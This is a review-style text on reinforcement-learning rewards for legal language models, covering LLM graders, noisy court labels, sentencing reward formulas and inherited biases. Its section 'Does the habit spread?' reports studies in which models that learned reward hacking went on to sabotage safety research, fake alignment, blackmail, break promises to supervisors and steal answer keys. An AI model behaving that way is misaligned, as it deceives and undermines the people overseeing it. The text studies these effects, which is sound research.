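Counting programs are easy to game, so many developers have a language model grade the reasoning instead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well such graders recognise the better of two answers in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*. They collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, on tasks ranging from reciting statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote criteria for each question, and a program or a language model scored the answers by those criteria. Law students then checked the pairs, and the final set contains only those on which they agreed with the automatic score.

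The best grader, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about as good as human annotators, who agreed with one another on 83.9% of pairs, excluding ties, in a blind check of a small sample. Smaller graders did worse, with Qwen3-8B at 75.7%. Training a grader specifically for law helped little. With 39,000 extra pairs, one version of Qwen3-8B rose to 79.0% and another fell to 73.0%.

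Showing the grader a reference answer helped more, raising Qwen3-8B to 82.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8%. On decision tasks, which include predicting prison terms, Claude rose from 87.5% to 96.1%. This fits the idea that stored answers are harder to game, but part of the gain comes from the benchmark's design, which ranks predicted prison terms by their distance from the reference term. The reference helped least on drafting documents, where many different texts can be good and developers most need a grader for the writing. Claude gained less than three points there, and two of the five graders did worse with the reference than without it.

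A grader's accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show how reliable it will be in training. Scattered errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but if the grader consistently prefers some surface feature, training will increase that feature until it stops raising the reward, as happened with citations. Length is an obvious candidate. The better answers in Huang and colleagues' pairs are a third longer on average, and nearly twice as long on decision tasks, so a grader biased toward long answers would look more accurate on this test than it should.

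*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that graders' bias towards long answers also varies between families of models, so a correction for one family may not work for another. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* that most of the models they tested on a general benchmark favoured short answers. On that benchmark, they scored each answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its words. Each logarithm is negative, so every extra word lowers the total. When they trained graders on questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, balancing the length of the preferred and rejected answers improved accuracy substantially. Their training pairs also reward a grader for preferring an answer that admits the documents are insufficient, which a reward for matching a ruling can't do.

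A reward that favors style is especially risky in legal writing, because polished text can hide an empty analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models wrote a ruling for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1's style was almost indistinguishable from a professional's, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

In a test closer to training, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each question and let a grader choose one. Its average score on two legal benchmarks rose from 51.0 to 54.3 with the best grader, and graders that did well on the fixed pairs generally chose better answers too. But choosing among four answers gives little chance to expose a grader's weaknesses. In reinforcement learning, a model answers thousands of questions and adjusts to whatever scored well, so it has many more chances to find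 them. Nobody appears to have trained a legal model against these graders for long enough to see which weaknesses it would find.

### Does the habit spread?

Padding an answer with Article 264 is a nuisance, but experiments on general models suggest that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that some models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims (recounted in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

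Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained it on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Only the runs that learned to cheat scored higher on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmail or framing a colleague. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never had. This suggests that the spread from cheating to other misconduct depends partly on whether the training presents the cheating as wrong.

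In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the two agree, so the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents saying either that the grader rewards finishing the task or that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

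In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a large Anthropic model after deliberately training it in 80 environments (sets of automatically scored tasks) that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems to steal an answer key, but it seemed well behaved when no grader was in view.

The evidence is less clear for small models like those in the legal experiments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on narrow tasks and found consistent misbehaviour beyond those tasks in only two, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sahoo and Shenk's model and Hu and colleagues' model each have eight billion. However, the twelve-model study used fine-tuning on examples, and Jose and Stastny saw the effect from reinforcement learning in a model with 70 billion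 parameters.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reward hacking in a legal task spreads to other behaviour. The closest experiment is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong legal advice, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers in four areas, including law, and misbehaviour spread in many cases. But neither model was gaming a reward, because both were trained directly to give wrong answers. In the same study, reward hacking on real programming tasks didn't cause broad misbehaviour, though it did increase deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

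Learning to hack rewards on legal tasks may lead to less dishonesty elsewhere than learning to cheat on code. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' training marks the tenth mention of Article 264 as dishonest, whereas a model that rigs a test is plainly evading the task. Inventing a case or a defendant's surrender is closer to lying, so a reward that encourages it might do more damage. Hu and colleagues' two runs would make a good first test, because they differ mainly in how long the citation reward stayed on. If the model with twelve citations per answer also proved less honest on unrelated questions, that would suggest the citation reward had affected more than its style.

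Højmark and colleagues' method would also work for sentencing. A researcher could train one copy of a legal model on documents saying that its grader prefers lenient sentences and another on documents saying that it prefers harsh ones, then give both copies the laptop case. If they proposed clearly different prison terms, the model would be adjusting the sentence to its grader as well as to the facts.

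## What wrong and inconsistent rulings do during training

A reward for matching a stored ruling is harder to game than a reward for the number of citations, but the ruling may be wrong, or another court may have decided a similar case the other way. The evidence on wrong labels comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where researchers know the correct answer and can corrupt the reward by a chosen amount.

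### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

A reward can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates in a single discrimination index, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = P(reward | correct answer) − P(reward | incorrect answer)

A perfect reward has J = 1. If a checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A reward given at random has J = 0, and one given for every incorrect answer and no correct answer has J = −1.

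Rad and colleagues then work out what GRPO does with such a reward on a single question. Let p be the probability that the model answers the question incorrectly. On average, a correct rollout's advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest version of their analysis, with one correct and one incorrect way to answer, p changes during training as follows:

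dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The left side is the speed at which p changes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns the correct answer, but if J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and training removes whatever ability the model had. At J = 0, training does not consistently push p either way. The factor p²(1 − p)² is 0 when p is 0 or 1, so a model that never gets a question right (p = 1) learns nothing about it.

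Rad and colleagues conclude that reward errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up, as long as J stays above 0. They estimate that a reward with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their equation implies that the slowdown grows as the model improves. Suppose the reward marks a quarter of correct answers wrong and a quarter of wrong answers right, which gives J = 0.5. Learning then runs at half the clean speed on a question the model gets right half the time, but at about a quarter of the clean speed on one it gets right 95% of the time. With a clean reward, σ shrinks as the answers become uniformly correct, and dividing by a smaller σ strengthens the push. Errors keep σ large, so the push gains less from this division.

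To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on 10,239 Python programming problems. A program checked each rollout against prepared tests, then flipped results at set rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
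|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The boundary lies where the theory predicts, and a J only slightly below 0 wiped out nearly everything the model could do. Cut-off answers may explain part of that collapse. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer answers, and their software gave zero reward to any answer it cut off, which would have lowered J further. The experiment covered only two passes through the data, so it shows that the model learns more slowly from noisy rewards, but not whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

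They might not have caught up if the developers had also penalised drift away from a reference copy of the model, as GRPO normally does. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference copy while the reward pushes it away, and training settles where the two balance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a penalty of fixed strength, errors in the reward always make this balance point worse, by an amount that depends on the penalty. For example, if a model starts with three correct rollouts in eight and the reward errs 20% of the time in each direction, a penalty weight of 1 gives a final success rate of about 67% under the paper's formula, compared with nearly 100% for a clean reward. With a weight of 0.1, both rates are above 99.9%.

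Another result in Rad and colleagues' analysis applies even when every ruling is right. If a model has several ways of reaching the correct answer to a question, all of them earn the same reward, but the one it used most often at the start becomes more common while the others become rarer. In the laptop case, a model that reaches "theft" more often through the word "night" than through the elements of the offence would, by this account, end up relying on the word.

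### Errors that change and errors that stay

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a program decided separately for each rollout whether to flip its result. A wrong ruling, however, stays the same each time the case comes up in training. This difference partly explains why two studies from 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how much noise matters.

The more reassuring study is *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, with 16 rollouts for each. Each time a problem came up, a new random draw with a set probability determined whether a program inverted the test results for all 16 rollouts, so that failing code earned the reward and working code didn't. They then measured the average share of tests that the model's code passed on 90 other problems, which was 0.890 after training without inverted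 results.

| Groups inverted | Change against clean training (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The model lost less than one point on average with up to 20% of groups inverted. The intervals are wide enough to include a loss of three or four points, and Plesner and colleagues say their figures don't establish a safe level of noise.

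Their explanation is that inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so a rollout that should have received +1.29 receives −1.29. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times its value without inversions. At f = 0.2, it is 60% of that value and still has the correct sign.

Zhu and Kang gave each question a fixed wrong answer. They were responding to an earlier study, which reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. When they rechecked that study's data, they found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, for example because a problem had several valid solutions and the answer key listed only one. They removed these answers and trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on the rest.

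Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. A model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With more than one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answers did worse than it had before training. Five newer variants of GRPO, tested with half the labels wrong, scored between 3.1% and 7.3% below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

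Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to law because people had made the errors in the labels. The task was to translate plain-English questions into database queries. Two researchers checked 600 examples from a widely used collection and corrected 372 of them (62%). Many of the errors came from ambiguous questions. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original labels than on the corrected ones.

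At low noise, the two studies hardly disagree. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5% with a tenth of the labels wrong is well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval for the same rate. At high noise, redrawn errors do more damage than fixed ones. When Plesner and colleagues inverted half the groups, the average score fell from 0.890 to 0.355, with large differences between runs, whereas Zhu and Kang's model lost only a few percent with half its labels wrong. J helps to explain the difference. Inverting half the groups at random brings J to about 0 for every problem. With fixed errors, half the questions keep a J of 1, so the model still learns correct answers from them even while the other half reward wrong ones.

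But for a question with a permanently wrong label, J never rises above 0, so more passes through the data don't help. They do help when errors are redrawn on each visit, because those errors average out. This difference is a likely but unproven explanation of the gap between the two studies, which also differ in subject, model and measure. Neither study tried both kinds of error on the same questions.

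Plesner and colleagues' own paper partly supports this. In two further runs, they replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. Such a judge tends to make the same mistake about similar programs, so its errors persist. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger and more accurate judge, the real score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 of clean training at the same point.

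### A wrong verdict and a wrong charge

None of these experiments used court rulings, so the calculations from here to the discussion of prison terms apply the definitions of J and the advantage to invented cases. They are not results from the studies.

Suppose a court wrongly dismisses a worker's claim for unpaid wages. The model writes eight rollouts, three of which correctly allow the claim. With a correct label, those three would each have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. With the court's mistaken label, the three correct rollouts get −1.29 and the five incorrect ones +0.77. Every incorrect answer earns the reward and no correct one does, so J = −1 for this case. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a wrong ruling reverses the sign of every advantage in the group each time the case comes up.

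The overall harm to the model depends on whether it can distinguish wrongly decided cases from the others. If 10% of verdicts are wrong and the errors have no pattern, J among similar cases is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The model trains on many similar cases rather than repeatedly on the same one, so the errors largely average out, much as they did for Plesner and colleagues. If the courts instead wrongly dismiss every claim by a worker without a written contract, and these claims make up 10% of all cases, the average J is still 0.8. But J is −1 for those claims, which can be identified from the facts. Training would teach the model the courts' mistake as a rule, and a developer who checked only the average error rate would not notice the problem.

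A wrong charge label has a different effect, because Chinese law has hundreds of charges. Suppose the record of the laptop case lists the charge as fraud, perhaps because the program that extracted the label misread the judgment. If all eight rollouts predict theft, every reward for the charge is 0 and the group gives no training signal on it. If one of the eight predicts fraud, it receives an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven that correctly predicted theft receive −0.38 each.

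The chance that a rollout matches a wrong label depends on how often the model names that charge. If the model names fraud in 1% of its rollouts, at least one rollout in a group of eight will match a wrong label of fraud about 8% of the time. At 5% the figure is 34%, and at 10% it is 57%. A label that no reader of the facts would consider, such as bigamy in a theft case, would therefore do almost no harm. Confusing theft with fraud or robbery would do much more, and both courts and models are more likely to make that kind of mistake.

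Zhu and Kang's mathematics data contained such tempting errors because the wrong labels were answers the untrained model had produced. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on these labels than on correct ones, since it only had to repeat mistakes it was already inclined to make. Its answers also became shorter and less varied, and Zhu and Kang describe the process as a loop of confirmation bias.

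Labels that almost never match the model's answers can still do harm. In another run, Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. Most groups should then have had no effect on training, yet the model ended 6.7% to 27.8% below its level before training. One possible reason is that a lucky match that is the only one in a group of 16 receives an advantage of about +3.87, so training reinforces whatever led to it, even if the model had given up and guessed. A legal collection with many absurd labels might cause similar damage, but nobody seems to have tested this.

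### Correcting for known error rates

If developers knew how often the rulings were wrong, they could try to compensate. El Mansouri and colleagues do this with a formula from research on noisy labels. Let a be the rate at which the reward accepts incorrect answers and b the rate at which it rejects correct ones. They replace each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Averaged over many random errors, a correct answer then earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, as with a clean reward. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because shifting and scaling all the rewards in a group doesn't change their advantages. The researchers therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or replace the noisy standard deviation with an estimate of the clean one.

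They first tested the method on errors they had added themselves. A small Qwen model trained on school mathematics solved 74.3% of test problems after clean training. With error rates of 20% and 30%, it solved 65.9%, or 70.6% with the correction. With rates of 40% and 50%, the correction raised the score from 48.4% to 56.3%, still far below the clean result. On harder problems, the correction raised a four-billion-parameter model's score only from 24.9% to 31.6%, compared with 52.2% for clean training.

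In a more realistic test, separate neural networks graded the answers, and El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the graders' error rates from about 1,500 questions with known solutions. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics. In programming, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. An incomplete correction, which adjusted the rewards but did not properly adjust the standard deviation, lowered one model's score from 76.5% to 72.8%.

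Some of these gains may have little to do with removing errors. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same pair of error rates for all questions, and in Dr. GRPO this multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/(1 − a − b). This has much the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference copy. That would also explain why one small model did better with errors and the correction (71.0%) than with clean rewards (65.7%). The researchers attributed that result to a regularising effect.

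A more basic limit of the method for rulings is that multiplying the advantages changes how strongly training pushes the model, but not which rollouts rank highest. In the wage case, the five rollouts that wrongly dismiss the claim would still rank above the three that allow it. Zhu and Kang gave a related correction the true share of wrong labels and found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with the correction performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than those trained on corrected labels.

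The error rates would also be hard to obtain. In mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues could compare the graders with an answer key, but in law someone would have to re-decide a large sample of cases to identify the wrong rulings. Lawyers would disagree about many of these cases, and some may have no wrong ruling to find.

### Courts that disagree

Suppose that in wage claims with the same relevant facts, the courts allow 60% and dismiss 40%, and that both results are legally defensible. If the model answers "allow" with probability x and gets a reward of 1 for matching the court and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. A model that allowed 60% of the claims, as the courts do, would average 0.52, and one that always allowed them would average 0.60. The average rises with x, so training pushes the model towards giving the majority ruling every time.

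If "allow" counts as the correct answer and the courts split 60 to 40 in its favour, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An undecided model then moves towards the majority answer at about a fifth of the speed it would have if the courts always agreed. If the courts split 51 to 49, J is 0.02 and the model moves at a fiftieth of the speed, but with enough training it still comes to give the majority answer every time.

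Some people would welcome that, because it treats like cases alike. But the model then gives a worker with a 49% chance of winning the same answer as one with no case. The majority may also be mistaken. If the minority of courts had the law right, J measured against the right answer is −0.2, and training moves the model away from a correct view it may have held at the start.

### Twelve months or twenty-four

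The reward for predicted prison terms gives partial credit, and the formula for that credit can favour shorter or longer predictions. Suppose that for a certain kind of theft the courts impose 12 months and 24 months equally often. Kang and colleagues score a predicted term by exp(−ξ × error / court's sentence), where ξ controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The table shows the average reward for three predictions under this formula, with ξ set to 1 and to 3 (JPO's actual setting), and under the formula from Judge-R1, which divides the error by the predicted term or the court's sentence, whichever is longer.

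| Formula | Predict 12 months | Predict 18 months | Predict 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPO's formula, ξ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| JPO's formula, ξ = 3 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Judge-R1's formula | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

JPO's formula gives the highest reward for predicting the shorter term. It divides the error by the sentence the court imposed, so predicting 24 months when the court gave 12 counts as an error of 100%, while predicting 12 when the court gave 24 counts as an error of 50%. Courts would have to impose 24 months in more than 55% of cases with ξ at 3, or more than 62% with ξ at 1, before predicting 24 got a higher reward than predicting 12. Judge-R1's formula does not favor either term. At JPO's actual setting, predicting the compromise of 18 months, which many people would consider the fairest estimate, gets by far the lowest reward.

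A reward formula that favours leniency doesn't necessarily produce a lenient model, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four rollouts propose 12 months, four propose 24, and they agree on everything else. If the court imposed 12 months, the shorter predictions get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. If it imposed 24, the signs swap. The gap between the rewards is larger in the first case (0.95 against 0.78 with ξ at 3), but the division removes that difference, so the effects cancel over equal numbers of both cases. The bias returns if the rollouts also differ in something else, such as the charge, because the standard deviation then reflects more than the gap in prison terms. It would also return under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Comparing the average term a trained model proposes with the average the courts imposed would show whether any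 bias remains.

### Rewarding an honest probability

When the courts split 60 to 40, the most useful answer is the split itself. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that stating the true probability gives the best average score. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When used as a reward, it takes a minus sign so that smaller errors get higher rewards. In the wage example, a forecast of a 60% chance of success gets an average reward of −0.24, compared with −0.25 for a forecast of 50% and −0.40 for a forecast of 100%.

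Forecasting researchers have already trained language models this way. Forecasts and rulings pose similar problems for training, since each event happens only once and an unlikely result doesn't make a forecast wrong. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, along with earlier news headlines. They had it state a probability for each question and rewarded it with the Brier score.

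On 1,265 later questions, their best system, which averaged several forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, but the betting market did best at 0.151. The trained system's calibration also improved, with an average error of 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1 and 0.043 for the market. When a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur.

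Standard GRPO spoiled the method because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also why it cancels the lean in the sentence formula. Suppose half the rollouts in the wage case give the worker a 60% chance of winning and half give 100%. In the 60% of such cases that the worker wins, the confident rollouts have the higher reward and an advantage of +1. In the other 40%, they have an advantage of −1. Their average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training favours certainty over the correct estimate of 60%. The Brier score works because a confident mistake loses much more reward than a confident success gains, and the division removes that difference.

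When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers began to mix English and Chinese or break off into fragments. Adding penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

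They also let the model see each question only once. When it saw questions again, it memorised the outcomes instead of learning to forecast. A legal model that trains on the same judgments several times runs a similar risk of memorising them, including the wrongly decided ones.

A developer who wants a definite answer as well as a probability can reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model state an answer and its confidence q, and pay it

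R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². In the wage example, "allow, 60% confident" earns 0.36 and "dismiss, 40% confident" earns 0.16. The model still gives the majority ruling, but it also reports that courts often decide otherwise.

Some proper scoring rules are unsafe in this role. With the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty, "allow, 60% confident" would earn about −0.07 on average. A model would do better by deliberately giving an absurd result with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules whose penalties have a limit, such as the Brier score.

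The researchers tested the combined reward on a model with seven billion parameters, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For some questions they removed the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model couldn't know it. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. A variant that was first fine-tuned on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty and then trained on mathematics had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply.

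A stated confidence of 60% can still mean either that the courts are divided or that the model doesn't know the law, and the reward is the same in both cases. The difference matters to a lawyer because more research helps only if the model doesn't know the law. A developer could test for the difference by giving the model the relevant statutes and precedents. If its confidence stayed near 60%, divided courts would be the more likely explanation.

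In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list calibration among the continuing weaknesses of forecasting systems built on language models. They also warn against inputs that contain information from after the forecast date, which makes a system look better than it is. Statements of facts taken from judgments are inputs of this kind. A legal model rewarded with the Brier score on such facts would learn probabilities that hold for disputes as judges describe them afterwards, so a worker who described the same dispute before the hearing would probably get an overconfident forecast.

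## What the rulings contain and what models inherit

The harm from noise depends on which rulings go into training. Before training starts, developers leave out cases that would be hard to score. The errors and leanings in the remaining rulings become part of the reward.

### The cases that developers leave out

Lee and colleagues built LEGIT from civil and administrative cases, which make up 69.4% of court cases in Korea. To exclude cases that depend on a judge's discretion, they removed every judgment containing any of four terms a lawyer had chosen: compensation for damages, negligence rate, liability rate, and compensation for pain and suffering. This probably removes most lawsuits over traffic accidents, because the court has to divide the blame and set compensation for pain and suffering. The search also removes judgments that mention damages only in passing and keeps discretionary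 ones that use other words.

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* filters CAIL2018 to remove death sentences, life terms, cases without a prison term, and cases with more than one charge or article, then randomly samples 82,138 of the remaining cases. The sample covers 42 charges, compared with 202 in the full collection.

After this filtering, each case has one article, one charge and one number of months, so a program can score a prediction without making a judgment, much as it would check the answer to a mathematics problem. But the developers select cases by their result, and when a new case begins, nobody knows whether the court will convict on one charge or two, or impose a prison term at all. Suppose one theft case in five ends without a prison term. A model that always predicts a prison term, and picks the right range in half of the filtered cases,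 would be right in only 40% of all theft cases.

Court data can include cases that fail early. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) used clerks' notes on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized American city to train a small neural network to predict what will happen at the next hearing. The 20 outcomes it can predict include a refusal of the charges and a finding of no probable cause, which means too little evidence to proceed. Rosen and Culotta filtered their data too, keeping only cases with one defendant and complete demographic details. They also added extra cases with rare outcomes, so outcome frequencies in their data differ from those in the city's courts.

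Two groups can also describe what seems to be the same filtered set differently. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) also used 82,138 cases from CAIL2018 for *RLJP*, a system that predicts judgments with logical rules. They list 164 articles, whereas the sentencing study lists 122. They list the same number for a much smaller collection of 1,698 cases, where the sentencing study counted 66. They may have counted every article on a fixed list, including those that never occur in the cases.

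### Mistakes in the record

Noise in the remaining rulings has three sources, each of which needs a different remedy: mistakes in the record, courts that decide similar cases differently, and leanings that many courts share.

Mistakes in the record are the easiest to find, because someone can reread the document. Lee and colleagues checked 50 of their 24,106 training cases and found that 46 (92%) were answerable. Three were partly answerable, because the published judgments had important numbers, such as sums of money, blacked out. One was unanswerable because most of its facts were in an attachment. At that rate, about 480 of the training cases would be unanswerable, but an estimate from a single case is very uncertain, and the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%.

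The issue trees that Gemini extracted also had flaws. In 5.2% of the 306 issues checked, a party had made a claim with no basis in the stated facts, and the judge had rejected it for lack of evidence. A model that reads only the facts can hardly foresee such a claim, but it still loses points for not covering it. Lee and colleagues corrected the test cases by hand but not the training cases, so the test scores are more reliable than the training rewards.

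Errors can also enter after extraction. Kang and colleagues cut off case descriptions at 2,048 tokens, which affected fewer than 0.1% of the cases in their own collection but about 4.2% of those from CAIL2018. Descriptions can end with a confession or a repayment, as in a fraud case printed in the sentencing study, so the cutoff may remove a fact that shortened the sentence.

Extraction can be quite accurate when the documents follow a set form. Rosen and Culotta also used text patterns to extract outcomes and found no errors in 100 entries they checked by hand. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

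### Courts that decide like cases differently

In the fraud case, a man from Hunan province cheated a buyer out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. Rules issued by Hunan's high court treat 50,000 yuan as a "huge" amount, which carries three to ten years in prison. The man confessed and repaid the money, and the court sentenced him to three years. If another province set the threshold at 100,000 yuan, the same fraud there would carry at most three years, and after a confession the sentence would probably be shorter.

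Both sentences would be lawful, and a lawyer who knew the province could predict the difference. But in Kang and colleagues' collection, names, dates and locations are missing or replaced by placeholders. Anonymising the judgments protects the people in them, but a model trained on the collection could be given the same facts with two different sentences and have no way to tell which local rule applied, so the lawful regional difference could look like noise.

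Courts can also differ in ways that have no legal importance. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that state the same rule about debtors who move property out of their creditors' reach. Each judgment cites only one or two of them. A reward for matching the court's citations would count citing any of the others as a mistake, which is partly why Lee and colleagues left citations out of their score.

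No developer of these systems appears to have measured how often courts disagree about like cases, but prediction scores set an upper limit on the rate. On CAIL2018, Zhang, Tian and colleagues predicted the right charge in 96.0% of cases and the right prison-term range, out of ten, in 54.7%. The courts therefore can't have departed from the usual charge for such facts in more than about 4% of those cases, or from the usual range in more than about 45%. The true rate for prison terms is probably well below 45%, because the model's mistakes and gaps in the written facts also lower its score. However, wording that hints at the result makes rulings look more predictable than they were before the hearing.

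### Leanings that many courts share

A bias shared by many judgments is harder to detect than a wrong entry, because each judgment can be within the legal range. *LLMs on Trial* cites a 2018 study which found that Chinese defendants whose official household registration is rural tend to receive heavier sentences than comparable defendants with urban registration. Detecting this pattern requires comparing many similar cases, and even then the two groups may differ in ways that the documents omit.

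Correcting the leaning would also require someone to decide whether the rural sentences were too long, the urban ones too short, or both, which can't be determined from the data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that public judgments may contain historical biases, but they don't describe any attempt to measure or remove them.

The format of the training data may limit how much of this a model can learn, because a judgment may state the defendant's sex or registration outside the section on facts. A model that isn't given the registration can't treat rural defendants differently because of it. It could still respond to related clues, such as a reference to a workers' dormitory. The sentences it gives all defendants would also reflect a mix of the heavier and lighter rulings.

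### Changing details that shouldn't matter

The largest test of such leanings in language models is JudiFair, the benchmark from *LLMs on Trial*. Legal experts and automatic tools prepared 1,100 Chinese judgments for each of 65 details that shouldn't affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, or whether the trial was open to the public. The researchers replaced each detail with alternatives, which gave 177,100 versions of the facts, and asked 16 models for a prison term. They excluded crimes where the detail does matter, as occupation does in bribery cases.

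For each model and each detail, they estimated the equation

ln(sentence + 1) = c + α × changed

The sentence is in months, and *changed* is 1 for the altered version and 0 for the reference version. Each judgment has its own constant, c, so α reflects differences between versions of the same case. If α were 0.1 for rural registration, a seven-month sentence would rise to about 7.8 months. With 96 alternatives to test and a 10% threshold for significance, about ten would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether each model had more significant effects than chance would produce.

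When set to give their most probable answer, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias. The defendant's wealth significantly affected sentences in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age did in one. Where the defendant's sex mattered, the models generally gave women lighter sentences, and where household registration mattered, they tended to give rural defendants heavier ones. On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments, although some of these changes may be random, since models can give different answers to identical questions. The main results count significant effects, so they show how common the biases are but not how many months they add.

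The pattern matches what earlier research found in real courts, which fits the idea that models inherit biases from rulings. But some of the details that changed the models' sentences, such as sexual orientation, rarely appear in Chinese judgments, so the models must have picked up those biases from other text.

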